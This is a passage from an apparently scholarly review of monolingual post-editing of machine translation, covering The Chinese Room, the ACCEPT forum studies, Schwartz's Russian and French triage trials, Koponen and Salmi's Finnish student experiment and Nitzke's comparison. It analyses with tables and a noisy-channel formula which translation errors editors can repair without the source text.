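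The editor sees the Chinese sentence with the machine translation, and lines connect the corresponding words. In one example the English begins "Two years ago this month", which is fluent but wrong. The crossing lines suggest that "two" belongs with "month", not "years". An editor with only the English would have had no reason to change the phrase. Later researchers tested a display of such lines by itself. The system also gives dictionary meanings for each Chinese word and character, and coloured brackets show which words form a phrase. The editor can select any part of the sentence and get several alternative translations of it from the machine, which translates that part separately. The editor can also search a collection of Chinese texts for similar phrases and see how people or machines have translated them.

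Eight people who did not know Chinese corrected four passages each, two with The Chinese Room and two with only the English machine translation. The passages were a product announcement, a report on Michael Jordan's knee injury and two extracts from a Chinese translation of Jack London's novel *Martin Eden*. Two bilingual judges scored every sentence, mainly for meaning, and Albrecht and colleagues converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. The raw output averaged 0.35. Editing with only the English raised the score to 0.42, and editing with The Chinese Room raised it to 0.53. A bilingual translator scored 0.83. Editing with The Chinese Room therefore closed a little over a third of the gap between the machine and the bilingual translator, compared with about a seventh for editing with only the English. It also took longer, at 6.3 minutes a sentence compared with 2.5, partly because people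 with only the English gave up more often.

The benefit depended on the text. On the product announcement, which the machine had translated fairly well, the full system made no difference (0.55 against 0.56). On the basketball report, it raised the score from 0.35 to 0.62. Four people used it for that report. The two who knew more about basketball scored 0.70 and 0.73, compared with 0.73 for the bilingual translator, and the other two scored 0.46 and 0.57. These results come closer than Koehn's to showing that a subject expert who doesn't know the source language can match someone who does, but they involve only two such people and one short article, and both people had a good deal of help with the Chinese.

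One sentence from the novel describes a nervous man who knocks into things like a frightened horse. The machine translation left several Chinese words in Latin letters, so part of it read "as a Lieju Wangbangbian almost Pengfan the piano stool". An editor who saw only the English tidied the first half of the sentence but left this part unchanged, and the judges scored the result at 0.26, below the raw output's 0.34. Another editor, who could look the words up in The Chinese Room, wrote that the man fell back and nearly knocked over the stool, and that version scored 0.78.

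Editors with more information did not always produce a more accurate text. The product announcement quotes Kasumi Nakanishi, a spokeswoman for the toy company Bandai, whose Japanese name the machine had turned into "SIN-West". No editor recovered her real name. One who worked without the extra tools left it as "SIN-West". Another, with the full system, called her West, changed her employer to the "U.S. Toy Manufacturing Group" and added that she was "soon to be Vice President". The judges gave the two versions almost the same score, 0.67 and 0.68, although the second editor had used fragments of real information to invent a job for her that most readers would believe.

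In other cases the editors knew that something was wrong but could not correct it, since repairing an error depends much more on the source than noticing one does. The Chinese character *měi* can mean "beautiful" or "the United States", and the machine translation of one line from the novel described the hero as "sensitive to the United States" when the original meant that he was responsive to beauty. Many of the participants suspected an error but could not find the right meaning with the dictionary and the other tools, which relied heavily on news texts.

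Albrecht and colleagues also calculated the average score if the best of the four edited versions of each sentence were chosen. It would rise to 0.70 with the full system and 0.54 without it, so different people had evidently solved different problems. But this calculation used the bilingual judges' scores to choose the best versions, and monolingual editors would need another way to tell which version was right.

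### Passing a sentence between speakers of the two languages

A person who reads the source language but not English could help with that choice. Such a person is often much easier to find than a bilingual, and may even be the author of the text. Around 2009, researchers in Japan and the United States independently designed procedures in which a monolingual speaker of each language works on the same sentence and machine translation carries it between them. Morita and Ishida described one such procedure in 2009. In related work, Lin and colleagues combined human and machine translation on the Language Grid, a Japanese platform that connects translation programs, dictionaries and people. Hu, Bederson and Resnik at the University of Maryland developed another system, MonoTrans.

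In the basic procedure, the machine translates the source sentence, and a speaker of the target language rewrites the output so that it makes sense. The machine translates this version back into the source language. A speaker of that language compares it with the original and, if the meaning has changed, rephrases the original or explains the difficult part. The machine translates the new wording, and the two speakers repeat the process until both are satisfied.

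Translating the text back into the original language can catch errors that a monolingual editor can't see. If a clinic notice goes into English with the wrong date, it comes back with the wrong date too, and a reader of the original language can see that it has changed.

A mistake in the back-translation can make a correct sentence look wrong, which adds another round. More seriously, two mistakes can cancel out, as could happen with Bar-Hillel's ambiguous *Hahn*. A system might translate *Der Hahn ist in der Küche*, meant as "the tap is in the kitchen", as "the cockerel is in the kitchen". The English is grammatical, if slightly odd. Translated back, it becomes the original German again, and the German speaker approves it. The English is still wrong, although neither person has made a mistake. The loop is most useful when an error changes the wording in both languages, as a wrong date does.

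It also changes the task, because the English editor now has indirect access to the source through someone who understands it. In 2011, Hu and colleagues studied monolingual editing for emergency responders, using Haitian Creole text messages sent after the 2010 earthquake. According to Koponen and Salmi, a clumsy translation was acceptable if it conveyed the meaning, so the evaluation scored fluency and adequacy separately, on five-point scales, and treated adequacy as more important.

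## 2013 to 2015: domain experts and volunteers as editors

Koehn had suggested that knowing the subject might make up for not knowing the source language. Over the next few years, researchers turned to editors who were more likely to know the subject, starting with users of an antivirus program.

### Software users correcting forum posts

Norton, the antivirus program, had support forums in several languages where customers answered one another's questions. Customers who read only German or French could not use solutions posted in English, and companies rarely pay to have such posts translated. *Community-based post-editing of machine-translated content* (Mitchell, Roturier and O'Brien, 2013) reported a pilot study in which eight forum users, four native speakers of German and four of French, corrected machine translations of English posts. Each text contained a subject line, a question and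 the reply that solved the problem, about 140 words in all.

The volunteers edited eight texts without the English source and four others with it on screen. Not all of them could read it easily, as they rated their own English from 2 to 5 out of 5. One researcher for each language then scored the raw and edited segments for fluency, comprehensibility and fidelity (the study's word for adequacy). The scoring was not blind, because one of the two researchers was also running the study.

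The table gives the percentage of segments whose score rose after editing, followed by the percentage whose score fell.

| | German, without source | German, with source | French, without source | French, with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 67 / 12 | 70 / 14 | 63 / 17 | 63 / 10 |
| Comprehensibility | 57 / 13 | 64 / 13 | 49 / 26 | 63 / 11 |
| Fidelity | 43 / 28 | 56 / 20 | 67 / 15 | 64 / 11 |

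The abstract's report that fidelity improved considerably more with the source text holds for German but not for French, where the source made almost no difference. In French, the share of segments that got better exceeded the share that got worse by 52 points without the source and 53 with it, compared with 15 and 36 in German. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the French volunteers may have known the product better. The volunteers' self-ratings fit this, since three of the four French volunteers rated their knowledge of Norton 4 out of 5, while two of the four Germans rated theirs 2.

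The German gap may be partly an accident. One German volunteer dropped out after finishing the texts without the source, so this person's work affects only the monolingual figures. This volunteer had the lowest self-rating for English and damaged the meaning of as many segments as they improved (13%). The instructions also told volunteers to make the text clearer and more fluent according to their own interpretation when they lacked the source, but to aim for a semantically correct translation when they had it. The texts differed too, although the researchers had tried to match them for length, vocabulary and similar features.

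The percentages probably also overstate how well individual editors did. The researchers added up all the editors' scores before counting improvements, so a segment could apparently count as improved because one person had repaired it. Individually, the German volunteers improved the meaning of 13%, 24%, 51% and 53% of segments across all the texts they edited, and the French volunteers improved 53% to 67%.

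Two segments show what the volunteers could and could not repair. The system translated "if so how do I do that" into German without the word for "that", and all four volunteers repaired the sentence, each in a different way. It translated "Thats what I was after" without a verb, as something like "This, what I after". Three volunteers left it unchanged. The fourth wrote the German for "At least that's what I thought", which scored 4 out of 4 for both fluency and comprehensibility but 0 for fidelity.

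That was only an aside in a forum post, but the same thing happened to a description of a fault. A customer complained that websites were showing readers' comments without the articles. The post was badly punctuated, and the German was so garbled that knowing Norton did not help. One volunteer deleted what made no sense and guessed at the rest. The result scored 3 for fluency, 4 for comprehensibility and 1 for fidelity, so another user could easily have understood the edited text and answered the wrong question.

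Volunteers still made some mistakes when they could see the source text. One customer joked, "Any ideas where I (or my wife) might have picked these fun things up?" A volunteer with the English on screen turned this into "No idea where my wife got those things from."

### The same texts with and without the source

The pilot was part of the ACCEPT project, which covered two settings: a commercial product forum and volunteer translation for Translators without Borders. *Data and report from user studies on monolingual post-editing* (Germann, Mitchell and Roguet, 2014) describes the project's last studies, one for each setting.

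The new forum study was better designed than the pilot and had a few more participants. Thirteen volunteers, some of them Symantec employees, edited 30 segments each. Everyone working into the same language had the same texts, either with or without the source. Three bilingual forum users scored the results without knowing who had produced them. They read each translation first and then its source, and scored the translation from 1 to 4, largely on whether the source improved their understanding. Carroll's raters had used a similar method in the 1960s.

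| | Raw output | Editors without source | Editors with source |
|---|---|---|---|
| English into French | 3.09 | 3.13, 3.15, 3.19 | 3.51, 3.52, 3.73 |
| French into English | 3.13 | 3.04, 3.10, 3.38, 3.52 | 3.17, 3.56, 3.60 |

Every editor into French who had the source scored higher than every editor who lacked it. Editing added an average of about 0.50 points with the source and 0.07 without it. This contradicts the pilot's French result and deserves more weight, because the texts were the same and the raters did not know whose work they were scoring. However, each group still had only three people.

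The English results are more mixed. Two of the four monolingual editors scored slightly below the raw output. Another scored 3.52, nearly as high as the best two editors who had the source. Germann and colleagues take this as confirmation that monolingual editing is useful if the editor knows the subject and the language well enough. That may be so, but they do not report measuring either kind of knowledge, so the only evidence that this editor had it is the score it is supposed to explain.

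The editors without the source changed less of the text. Their average edit rate was 15% in French and 13% in English, compared with 19% and 20% for those with the source. Germann and colleagues suggest that these editors could not correct some errors without the source. The edit rate did not correlate with the quality scores across individual editors.

### Medical texts and a better translation system

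For the other setting, the project paid sixteen people, most of them students at the University of Edinburgh, to edit English translations of two French documents, a report by Doctors without Borders on cholera relief in Haiti and a manual on baby massage. The recruiters asked for familiarity with medical terms, but the texts required very little of it, so the study provides little evidence about medical experts.

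The editors could use the internet, and all of them did. Several looked up "Plumpy'Nut", a brand of peanut paste for malnourished children, and many searched for the numerous acronyms in the cholera report. A relatively small number of segments took most of their time. They also had the same instruction, to change as little as possible and as much as necessary, but interpreted it very differently. The lightest editor made about 5 edits per 100 words and the heaviest made 28.

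For part of the work, the editors could highlight a phrase and ask for alternative translations, as Koehn's students and the users of The Chinese Room could. One person asked 167 times and accepted 22 suggestions. Only two of the sixteen editors called the tool at least somewhat useful. Eight saw no need for it, and six found the suggestions too poor.

Judges then compared 105 randomly chosen pairs of segments with a human translation. Each pair consisted of a monolingual editor's version and a bilingual editor's version of the same text. The judges preferred the monolingual version in 45 pairs and the bilingual one in 29, and found the other 31 about equal.

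The comparison cannot show how much the source text is worth, because the two groups did not start from the same raw output. As Germann and colleagues point out, the bilingual editors corrected output from the project's baseline system, while the monolingual editors corrected output from an improved version with more training data and better adaptation to the subject. The bilingual editors may also have been writing in a second language, since most of them came from the University of Rennes. The result does suggest that a better translation system can make up for not having the source, which is useful for an organisation that finds it easier to improve its system than to recruit bilinguals. The researchers concluded that monolingual editing can equal bilingual editing, but only when the raw output is good to begin with.

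### Editors who would not do without the source

The project had planned a monolingual group among its French-speaking volunteers too, but everyone assigned to it switched to working with the source text. In the previous year's studies, editors with some knowledge of the source language had strongly preferred to see the source text.

Mitchell (2015), in *Community Post-Editing of Machine-Translated User-Generated Content*, found the same preference in a larger study with German forum users. She wanted to record the moments when editors felt that the German alone was not enough, so the screen hid the English until they clicked a switch. All but one of the volunteers, including those with weak English, turned the English on for every task. Mitchell could not record those moments because nearly everyone wanted the source from the start.

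The volunteers in the pilot had complained that the raw output was too poor, and the later volunteers may have expected output of the same quality. Whatever their reasons, a volunteer project that hid the source from people who can read some of it would lose information and might lose volunteers, though hiding it makes sense in an experiment. Monolingual editing is therefore realistic mainly where the editor cannot read the source language at all.

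### Eight editors and 3,003 Russian sentences

*Machine Translation and Monolingual Postediting* (Schwartz, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) describes a trial at the US Air Force Research Laboratory in which eight native speakers of English corrected a statistical system's translation of 175 Russian news articles, the complete Russian–English test set for that year's WMT workshop. Seven of the editors knew no Russian. The eighth had taken two semesters of it at university several years earlier and remembered a few words. The editors worked without dictionaries or search engines, and several estimated that they finished about four articles an hour, or roughly a sentence a minute.

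A judge who did not know Russian compared each edited sentence with the reference translation and passed or failed it, as Koehn's judges had done. Of the 3,003 sentences, 1,916 (63.8%) passed. Individual editors' pass rates ranged from 44.8% to 72.0%. Koehn's professional translators had scored about the same, so these editors at first appeared to have reached a professional level.

The comparison is weak. One person made all the judgements and, by agreement, did not fail a sentence for a misspelled name. That person was also one of the eight editors, had edited almost a third of the sentences, and gave their own work the highest pass rate.

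Bilingual judges checked those 950 sentences. They decided that 63% conveyed the whole meaning, including a few that were better than the reference, 25% conveyed most of it, and 12% had serious faults. The figure in the paper's abstract, "up to 87.8%" of sentences conveying all or most of the meaning, comes only from the editor with the highest pass rate, so the other seven would probably have scored lower.

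The monolingual judge and the bilingual judges had fairly similar overall pass rates, but they often disagreed about individual sentences. Of the 684 sentences that the monolingual judge passed, the bilinguals found some meaning missing or wrong in 168, about a quarter, although only 22 of these had serious faults. Of the 266 that the monolingual judge failed, the bilinguals found 83 completely adequate. A single monolingual judge's verdicts therefore give a rough idea of an editor's overall accuracy but are poor evidence about any particular sentence.

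Nobody scored the raw output for the whole test set by hand, so it is unclear how much the editors improved it. The edited text had the highest BLEU score of that year's Russian–English entries, but editing had raised the score only from 31.5 to 33.0.

### Sentences first written in English

Several of the editors said they could tell which articles were originally written in English, because these were much easier to correct. The workshop's organisers had built the test set from English and Russian articles and had professionals translate each one into the other language, so a good part of the Russian "source" text was itself a translation from English.

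After the organisers released the original language of each sentence, Schwartz sorted the results by that language in *Monolingual Post-Editing by a Domain Expert is Highly Effective for Translation Triage* (2014). Of the sentences first written in English, 71% had passed, compared with 57% of those first written in Russian. Seven of the eight editors did worse on the Russian originals, including one whose pass rate was 43% on those and 72% on the English ones.

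The likely reason is word order. Russian marks who did what with word endings, so a Russian reporter can put the words in the order "the minister criticised a deputy" and mean that a deputy criticised the minister. A system that handles the endings badly may keep that order and produce a fluent English sentence with the roles reversed. A Russian translator who starts from the English sentence "A deputy criticised the minister" is more likely to keep the English order, so the machine has little to rearrange when it translates the sentence back, and the editor is in effect restoring the original English.

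The mixture raises the overall result above what a user of such a service would get. Judging by the percentages, about half of the test set was originally written in English, but someone who needs to read the Russian press wants articles that Russians wrote for other Russians. For that purpose, 57% is the better estimate. But the two groups contained different articles, so some of the difference could come from the topics of the Russian originals, which may have been less familiar to the editors. BLEU scores showed no consistent effect and were on average slightly higher for the Russian originals, which Schwartz could not explain. The human judgments are better evidence, and they agree with what the editors said they had noticed.

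### Lines between the words

Editors in the Russian trial saw the Russian sentence above the machine translation, with lines connecting words in the two, called alignment links, as in The Chinese Room. Schwartz (2014), in *An open source desktop post-editing tool*, explains how people who could not read Russian used these links. The system sometimes moved a phrase out of its quotation marks or brackets. An editor could find the punctuation in the Russian, follow the links from the words inside it, and put the right English words back inside the punctuation.

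Schwartz, Lacruz and Bystrova (2015), in *Effects of Word Alignment Visualization on Post-Editing Quality & Speed*, measured the effect of word-alignment links, but with bilingual editors. Six translation students who knew Russian and English each edited two news articles, one with the links and one without. A translator scored the results on a scale where 10 means the English conveys the full meaning and 12 means it is better than the reference translation. The raw output averaged 6.1, and the edited versions averaged 7.85 without the links and 8.35 with them. All six students did better with the links. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.027), although six people and two articles are a small sample.

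Students of Spanish did the same with two Spanish articles, whose machine translations were better, averaging 7.1 out of 10. The links made no significant difference for these articles (8.22 against 8.02). The researchers argue that the links help people recover from particular kinds of error, such as scrambled word order, and that good output contains too few of these errors for the links to matter.

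A bilingual editor who follows a link to a Russian word can read it, but a monolingual editor learns only the word's position. Monolingual editors can therefore use the links to see that a phrase has moved, but not that the system has chosen the wrong meaning for it. They might still gain more from the links than bilinguals do, because they have no other access to the source.

The translator also scored a monolingual editor's version of the two Russian articles from the 2014 trial, mixed in with the students' work. It was better than the raw output, and its average was higher than that of one bilingual student working without the links. The higher average is less impressive because the monolingual editor had used the links and one of the two articles was first written in English. The student's score without links came only from the other article, which was first written in Russian.

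### One specialist and a French article

When Schwartz and colleagues set out the hypothesis behind the Russian trial, they suggested that a good result could let monolingual editors pass only the hardest sentences to bilinguals. The 2014 paper with the figures on original language also describes the first test of this kind of triage.

The text was a French research article about using machine translation on a work of literature, divided into 241 segments. The editor was a native English speaker who had no training or experience in French but was an expert in the article's subject. For each segment, the editor saw three English translations, from Google Translate, the mainly rule-based system Systran and the statistical system Moses, and could combine them freely. The editor then gave each finished segment one of four labels. "Confident" meant that it needed no check, "verify" that it was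 probably right but a bilingual should look at it, "partially unsure" that a bilingual should deal with a particular passage, and "completely unsure" that a bilingual should deal with the whole segment.

After the bilingual editor had dealt with the doubtful segments, a different person who knew both languages judged the complete translation.

| Editor's label | Segments | Judged fully correct | Who had worked on them by then |
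|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 209 | 202 | Monolingual editor only |
| Verify | 11 | 10 | Both editors |
| Partially unsure | 13 | 11 | Both editors |
| Completely unsure | 8 | 8 | Bilingual editor, with or without the draft |

The editor was therefore confident about 209 segments (86.7%), and 202 of those (96.7%, although the paper gives 96.5%) were fully correct. No other trial of monolingual editing from these years came close to this result.

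Schwartz prints the seven confident segments that fell short. One is a web address, which the judge probably marked down because the English lacked a stray space that appears in the French. Two others read well but differ from the source. The French article opens by stating that current techniques make it possible to produce translations of ever higher quality. The English version is "Current machine translation (MT) techniques continue to improve." A clause is missing, but the sentence would seem plausible to anyone in the field. The editor may have omitted the clause, since it is unlikely that all three systems did. In the other segment, the French word for a literary work became "the data", which is just as plausible in a research article.

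The remaining four contain oddities that are noticeable from the English alone. In one, a questionnaire for readers of the translated book establishes "the profile of the player". The mistake is surely "player", although Schwartz blames the word "readers" later in the sentence. The French *lecteur* can mean a reader or a device that plays discs, and the rest of the sentence makes clear which is meant. Another segment has remarks "delivered in the state" where the French means "as they are". The last two, "the most technical of the work aspects" and "The text you have successfully reproduces faithfully the content", are ungrammatical. A second English speaker would probably have questioned all four. In this small sample, misplaced confidence came from inattention more often than from the lack of a source text.

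### Could the editor tell which segments were wrong?

Triage depends on how accurately editors label their confidence. An editor who is confident about a wrong sentence lets an error reach the reader, and one who doubts a correct sentence wastes the bilingual's time. The study measures the first kind of mistake, at 7 in 209, but not the second, because the judge saw the 32 doubtful segments only after the bilingual had worked on them. Their high scores therefore don't show how good the monolingual editor's versions were.

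For the same reason, nobody can calculate what share of the faulty segments the editor caught. If all 32 doubtful segments were wrong at first, the editor caught 32 out of 39. If only seven were wrong, the editor caught half of the faulty segments and sent 25 correct ones to the bilingual unnecessarily. Scoring the doubtful segments before the bilingual saw them would have shown how many were wrong.

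The study also does not show how much the editor's expertise contributed. Schwartz set out to test whether subject knowledge makes monolingual editing more successful, but no non-expert edited the same article. The Russian trial is not a fair comparison, because it used a different language, a single translation system and a different standard of judgement. The editor also had other advantages. French is easier for machines to translate into English than Russian is, and disagreements between the three translations pointed to possible errors. The article was about machine translation, so the editor would also have known how such systems go wrong, which an expert in another field might not. Schwartz acknowledges that the study had only one editor and one document, and planned to include more of both, with non-experts among the editors.

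### For and against triage

The argument for triage starts from the shortage of qualified translators. Schwartz describes monolingual editing as a middle ground between professional translation and raw output. In his study, a bilingual had to handle only 13% of the segments. Most organisations with a backlog of foreign documents would find that attractive, even if their own editors did considerably worse.

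Nitzke, whose own experiment found many more content errors when translators worked without the source, has three objections to the proposal in the Russian trial. She has doubts about its cost and about translating sentences out of context, and she argues that a text becomes less consistent and harder to read as more people work on it. An organisation could deal with most of these difficulties by giving the bilingual the whole document with the doubtful segments marked, and by having one person read through the result for style. The cost depends on who the expert is. A scientist who wants to read the article anyway may not count the time as an extra expense, but a company that has to hire an engineer may well find a specialised translator cheaper.

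Her other objection is that the quality of the monolingual editor's work remains uncertain unless a bilingual checks it, and this is harder to answer. Schwartz's judge estimated that a bilingual would need about 15 minutes to correct the segments that were still imperfect, but that assumes the bilingual already knows which ones they are. The judge had found them by comparing every segment with the French. In ordinary use, a bilingual would have to check all 209 segments to find the seven faulty ones, which would cancel much of the saving.

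Whether an organisation can accept those errors depends on what the translation is for. Nitzke accepts that monolingual editing could usually serve people who only want to gather information, and a researcher who skims a French article loses little if one clause is missing. For specialised texts that go out to users, she considers the risk of injury or material damage too high to check them without the source, even if the checker is a subject expert. At an error rate of 3%, a set of instructions with 209 sentences would contain about seven mistakes that the expert had marked as safe.

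## 2014 to 2016: which errors can be repaired without the source

In their experiment with Finnish students, Koponen and Salmi judged every sentence before and after editing and scored meaning separately from language. This makes it possible to separate the sentences that the machine had already translated correctly from those that the editor corrected and those that the editor made worse. An overall success rate combines the first two groups and does not show the third, so an organisation cannot use it to decide which sentences it can safely leave to a monolingual editor.

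### Repairs and damage

Each of the 48 students edited one article, either a piece from *The Economist* about how people use communication technology or a story from *Time* about an insect new to Britain. Some edited Google's statistical translation and others edited the output of a rule-based system. They worked in a table with one sentence per row, so they could use the rest of the article as context. A student who did not want to change a sentence could mark it "nothing to correct" or "unintelligible".

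The raw output was poor. Of its 120 sentences, 30 had the right meaning, and 21 of those came from the rule-based system. Only six of the 30 were also free of language errors. The table shows what the students did with the sentences. It counts each student's treatment of each sentence as a separate case, 1,444 in all, and omits eleven in which a student neither edited nor marked the sentence.

| Meaning of the raw sentence | Edited, meaning then right | Edited, meaning then wrong | Marked unintelligible | Marked as needing no change |
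|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (351 cases) | 213 | 60 | 21 | 57 |
| Wrong (1,082 cases) | 303 | 460 | 310 | 9 |

The students edited 763 sentences whose meaning was wrong in the raw output and corrected 303 of them (40%). They also edited 273 sentences whose meaning was already right and made 60 of them wrong (22%). They therefore spoiled about one sentence for every five they corrected.

Both rates depend on which sentences the students chose to edit. They gave up on 310 of the wrong ones, presumably the hardest, and if those count as failures, the repair rate drops to 28%. They also left 57 good sentences alone, and including these lowers the damage rate to 18%. Many students worked on the same 30 sentences, so a few awkward ones could greatly affect the damage figures. Some of the "damage" may be a matter of judgement, although Koponen and Salmi compared their verdicts on different versions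 of a sentence to keep them consistent.

Editing still helped overall, raising the share of sentences with the right meaning from about 25% to 40%, because so much of the raw output was wrong. If editors repaired and spoiled sentences at the same rates in better output, editing would do more harm than good once a little over 60% of the raw sentences had the right meaning, because there would be more good sentences to spoil and fewer bad ones to repair. The rates would probably change, since people rewrite less when a text reads well. Even so, a project that improves its translation system cannot assume that editing will still help.

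The students marked a wrong sentence as needing no correction in only nine of 1,082 cases. But they may not always have noticed that the meaning was wrong, because almost all of these sentences also contained language errors, and a student could fix a bad word ending without suspecting the meaning. Only three of the 120 raw sentences were grammatical but wrong. Students saw one of these three in 34 cases. They accepted it unchanged once and repaired it eight times.

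The students were less careful about the language, which they could correct without the source. Of the 516 edited sentences with the right meaning, 210 still contained language errors. Students left the English title "Ms" in the Finnish text, corrected one error in a sentence but not the next, or changed a word without adjusting the words that had to agree with it. Many complained in their course journals that the number of errors made the work cumbersome and that they would not be happy to do it for a living. Low motivation may therefore explain some of the failures in this experiment. The students showed no sign of fatigue, however, as they did no worse on sentences late in the text than on early ones.

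### Errors that context repaired

Koponen and Salmi then examined the easiest and hardest sentences. In 15 sentences, all the students or all but one arrived at the right meaning, and in 31, at most one student did. The machine had translated four of the easy sentences correctly. The other eleven averaged 13 words and 2.6 errors, while the hard ones averaged 24 words and 7.6 errors.

They classified the errors by adapting a scale by the linguist Irina Temnikova, which ranks ten types of error by how much mental effort they should take to correct. Wrong endings on otherwise correct words are at the easy end. Wrong words, missing words and mistranslated idioms come next, and errors of punctuation and word order are at the hard end.

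Wrong endings were usually easy to correct. In a sentence about a spider that "turned out to be quite common", the statistical system put the Finnish adjective into the plural, and eleven of twelve students got the sentence right. Students could also correct several errors at once if the situation was familiar. The *Economist* article mentions the director of a food-processing factory near Geneva, who faced a staff revolt after trying to keep mobile phones out of the work area. The rule-based system left "food-processing" in English with a question mark after it and implied that the phones were trying to enter the building by themselves. All twelve students produced the right meaning, because they could work out what a factory director would want to ban.

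The sentence about giving a new species a "proper name – that is to say, a Latin one" shows that the number of wrong words is a poor guide to difficulty. The rule-based system mistranslated the key term as "proper noun", yet ten of eleven students understood the sentence, probably because they knew that species have Latin names. The statistical system translated "proper name" correctly and put the words in the right order, but seven words had the wrong endings and the word for "like" in "scientists like Barclay" was missing. Only one student in twelve understood this version. Finnish relies heavily on endings to show how words relate, so the students could not tell who was doing what even though they had most of the right words.

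A single wrong word ending could make a sentence hard to repair. In the *Time* story, the entomologist Barclay doubts that climate change is responsible for Britain's new inhabitants, the insects. The statistical system dropped "new" and chose an ending that made climate change accountable *to* Britain's inhabitants. Six of twelve students called this unintelligible and one repaired it. Another wrote that Barclay was not convinced that Britain's inhabitants were responsible for climate change, which is plausible for a scientist in a news story but is not what the original said.

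*Machine Translation Post-editing and Effort* (Koponen, 2016) summarises an earlier study in which Krings measured translators' repairs by type of error. Without the source, the translators corrected 79% of errors overall. They corrected more than 90% of errors in word order, punctuation and style, but only 54% of those in which the machine had turned one part of speech into another, such as a noun into a verb. The errors that remained seriously altered the meaning. Editing without the source was slightly faster than editing with it, but Krings did not consider it workable.

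Krings's 79% can't be compared directly with the Finnish students' 40%, because Krings counted errors and Koponen and Salmi counted sentences. An editor with an independent 79% chance of correcting each error would correct all four errors in a four-error sentence only 39% of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, because one error can remove the clue that would help with another, but the calculation still shows how an editor can correct most of the errors in a text and leave errors in most of its longer sentences.

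The studies disagree about word order. Krings's translators rarely failed to correct word order errors, Temnikova's scale places them among the hardest errors, and Koponen concluded that the Finnish data did not settle the matter, perhaps because Finnish word order is fairly free. The disagreement makes sense if the difficulty of correcting an error depends on its result and not its type. A misplaced word that makes the sentence ungrammatical is easy to find and put back. But if the sentence still reads well with the roles reversed, as sometimes happened in the Russian news articles, the editor sees nothing to correct. Koponen makes a similar point using Lacruz and colleagues' distinction between mechanical errors, which do not affect the meaning and can be recognised without the source, and transfer errors, which change the meaning and are harder to recognise. Errors of the same type can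 be either, depending on the context.

### Errors that nobody repaired

The *Economist* article reports research which found that people with "unlimited cheap or free calls" do not phone much more often or talk for much longer. The rule-based system left out ten words of the English sentence and produced Finnish that roughly means "even when people are called, does not increase significantly". Seven of twelve students marked the sentence unintelligible, and the other five edited it without success.

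The sentence contains two errors. The students could see that "does not increase" lacks a subject, but they could not supply it because the output gives no hint of what it was. "People are called" is a mistranslation, but it looks fine, and none of the five noticed or changed it.

In the *Time* story, the same system translated "a decade and a half" as "quite a decade", because it treated the phrase as an idiom like "a party and a half", meaning quite a party. Nine of eleven students edited the sentence, but nobody worked out that the period was fifteen years. Some sensibly deleted "quite a", which made the text read better but removed the only sign that the number was wrong.

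Another failure came from the phrase "asking people to keep logbooks". The rule-based system parsed "people" as a verb, as in "to people an island", so the Finnish had a noun meaning "asking" followed by a verb meaning "populates". The sentence contained eight other errors, and no student guessed its meaning. A reader who translated the Finnish verb back into English might have arrived at "people". All the students had probably learned English at school, and the untranslated words showed that it was the source language, but knowing English is of little use to an editor who does not think of translating back into it.

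### Repair as a problem of inference

These results follow a pattern that probability theory can describe. An editor without the source is trying to work out a hidden message from a distorted signal. Carl and Schaeffer, in *Sketch of a Noisy Channel Model for the translation process*, set out the standard formula for such problems, which statistical translation systems also used. They apply it to translators' keystrokes and eye movements, but it fits the monolingual editor just as well:

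P(source | output) ∝ P(output | source) × P(source)

The left side is what the editor wants to know, the probability of each possible source sentence given the output. It is proportional to P(output | source) times P(source). P(output | source) is the probability that the system would produce this output from that source sentence. P(source) is the probability, judged before seeing the output, that the author wrote that sentence at this point in the text.

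Different kinds of knowledge improve different parts of the formula. A subject expert can better judge what an author is likely to have written, and so estimates P(source) more accurately. Someone who knows the source language, or how translation systems go wrong, can better judge which sentences could have led to this output. Subject knowledge was enough for the students who repaired "proper noun". The students who met "an asking populates" needed knowledge of the language or the system, because knowing about telephone research would not lead them from that phrase to "asking people".

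If two source sentences would produce the same output, an editor who sees only the output cannot tell which was the original and has to choose whichever is more likely in context. The system would presumably have translated "quite a decade" and "a decade and a half" identically, and an editor who had never seen the English had no reason to consider fifteen years. Koehn's students had the same problem with names, since many foreign names could have ended up as "Strong zhuo".

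The notice about the clinic that closes on 14 May can show this in numbers. Suppose that a system drops the first digit from one two-digit date in a hundred and makes no other mistakes with dates. An editor reads "The clinic closes on 4 May" and knows nothing else about the date. The source may give 4 May, 14 May or 24 May, which are equally likely beforehand. A source with 4 May always produces this output, and each of the others produces it one time in a hundred. The probability that the date is right is

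1 ÷ (1 + 0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 98%

The editor should leave the date alone, even though it will be wrong in two cases out of a hundred. Reading the sentence more carefully cannot help, because it looks the same whether the date is right or wrong.

Now suppose that an earlier paragraph invites patients to a talk at the clinic on 10 May. A closure from 4 May is then very unlikely, so the editor has found the error. But 14 May and 24 May are still equally probable, and an editor who picks one will be wrong half the time. Editors can therefore detect an error from context without being able to correct it, as with the free calls. An honest editor would mark the date as doubtful, but one told to produce a finished text will probably choose a date, and the reader will not know that it was a guess.

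The formula also explains why the most damaging errors are often the hardest to repair. An editor who relies on what is likely will bring the text closer to what people expect, but people often read to learn something they did not expect. The finding about free calls was worth reporting because most readers would have predicted the opposite. For the same reason, Bar-Hillel refused to let editors guess at rare words, which carry the most information.

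Knowing where the errors are makes repair much easier. *QuickEdit* (2017) describes a program that rewrites a translation after someone crosses out the words to change. In one test, the program received markers on every incorrect word, and one version had no access to the source. On one set of French–English sentences, it raised the BLEU score from 37.0 to 47.7 without the source and to 49.7 with it, so the markers alone accounted for most of the gain. On another test set, the score rose from 27.4 to only 29.3 without the source, compared with 34.6 with it. BLEU does not measure how often the program recovered the right meaning. Human monolingual editors also don't normally get such markers, which are a strong hint. For example, an editor who is told that "4" is wrong in the clinic notice can rule out the most probable date.

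### Translators working without the source

The study of Finnish students had no comparison group that could see the English text, so its results do not show how many of the errors came from the missing source. Nitzke's German study provides that comparison. Each of her 24 translators edited two machine translations without the source, edited two with it, and translated two texts from scratch. The texts were mostly from newspapers and were 100 to 148 words long, and the machine translations came from Google Translate. She rotated the texts so that each appeared equally often in each task. The participants could use the internet and had no time limit.

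Nitzke counted surface errors (those visible in the German alone) and content errors separately.

| Average per text | Edited without source | Edited with source | Translated from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface errors | 1.30 | 1.56 | 1.47 |
| Content errors | 2.23 | 0.30 | 0.61 |

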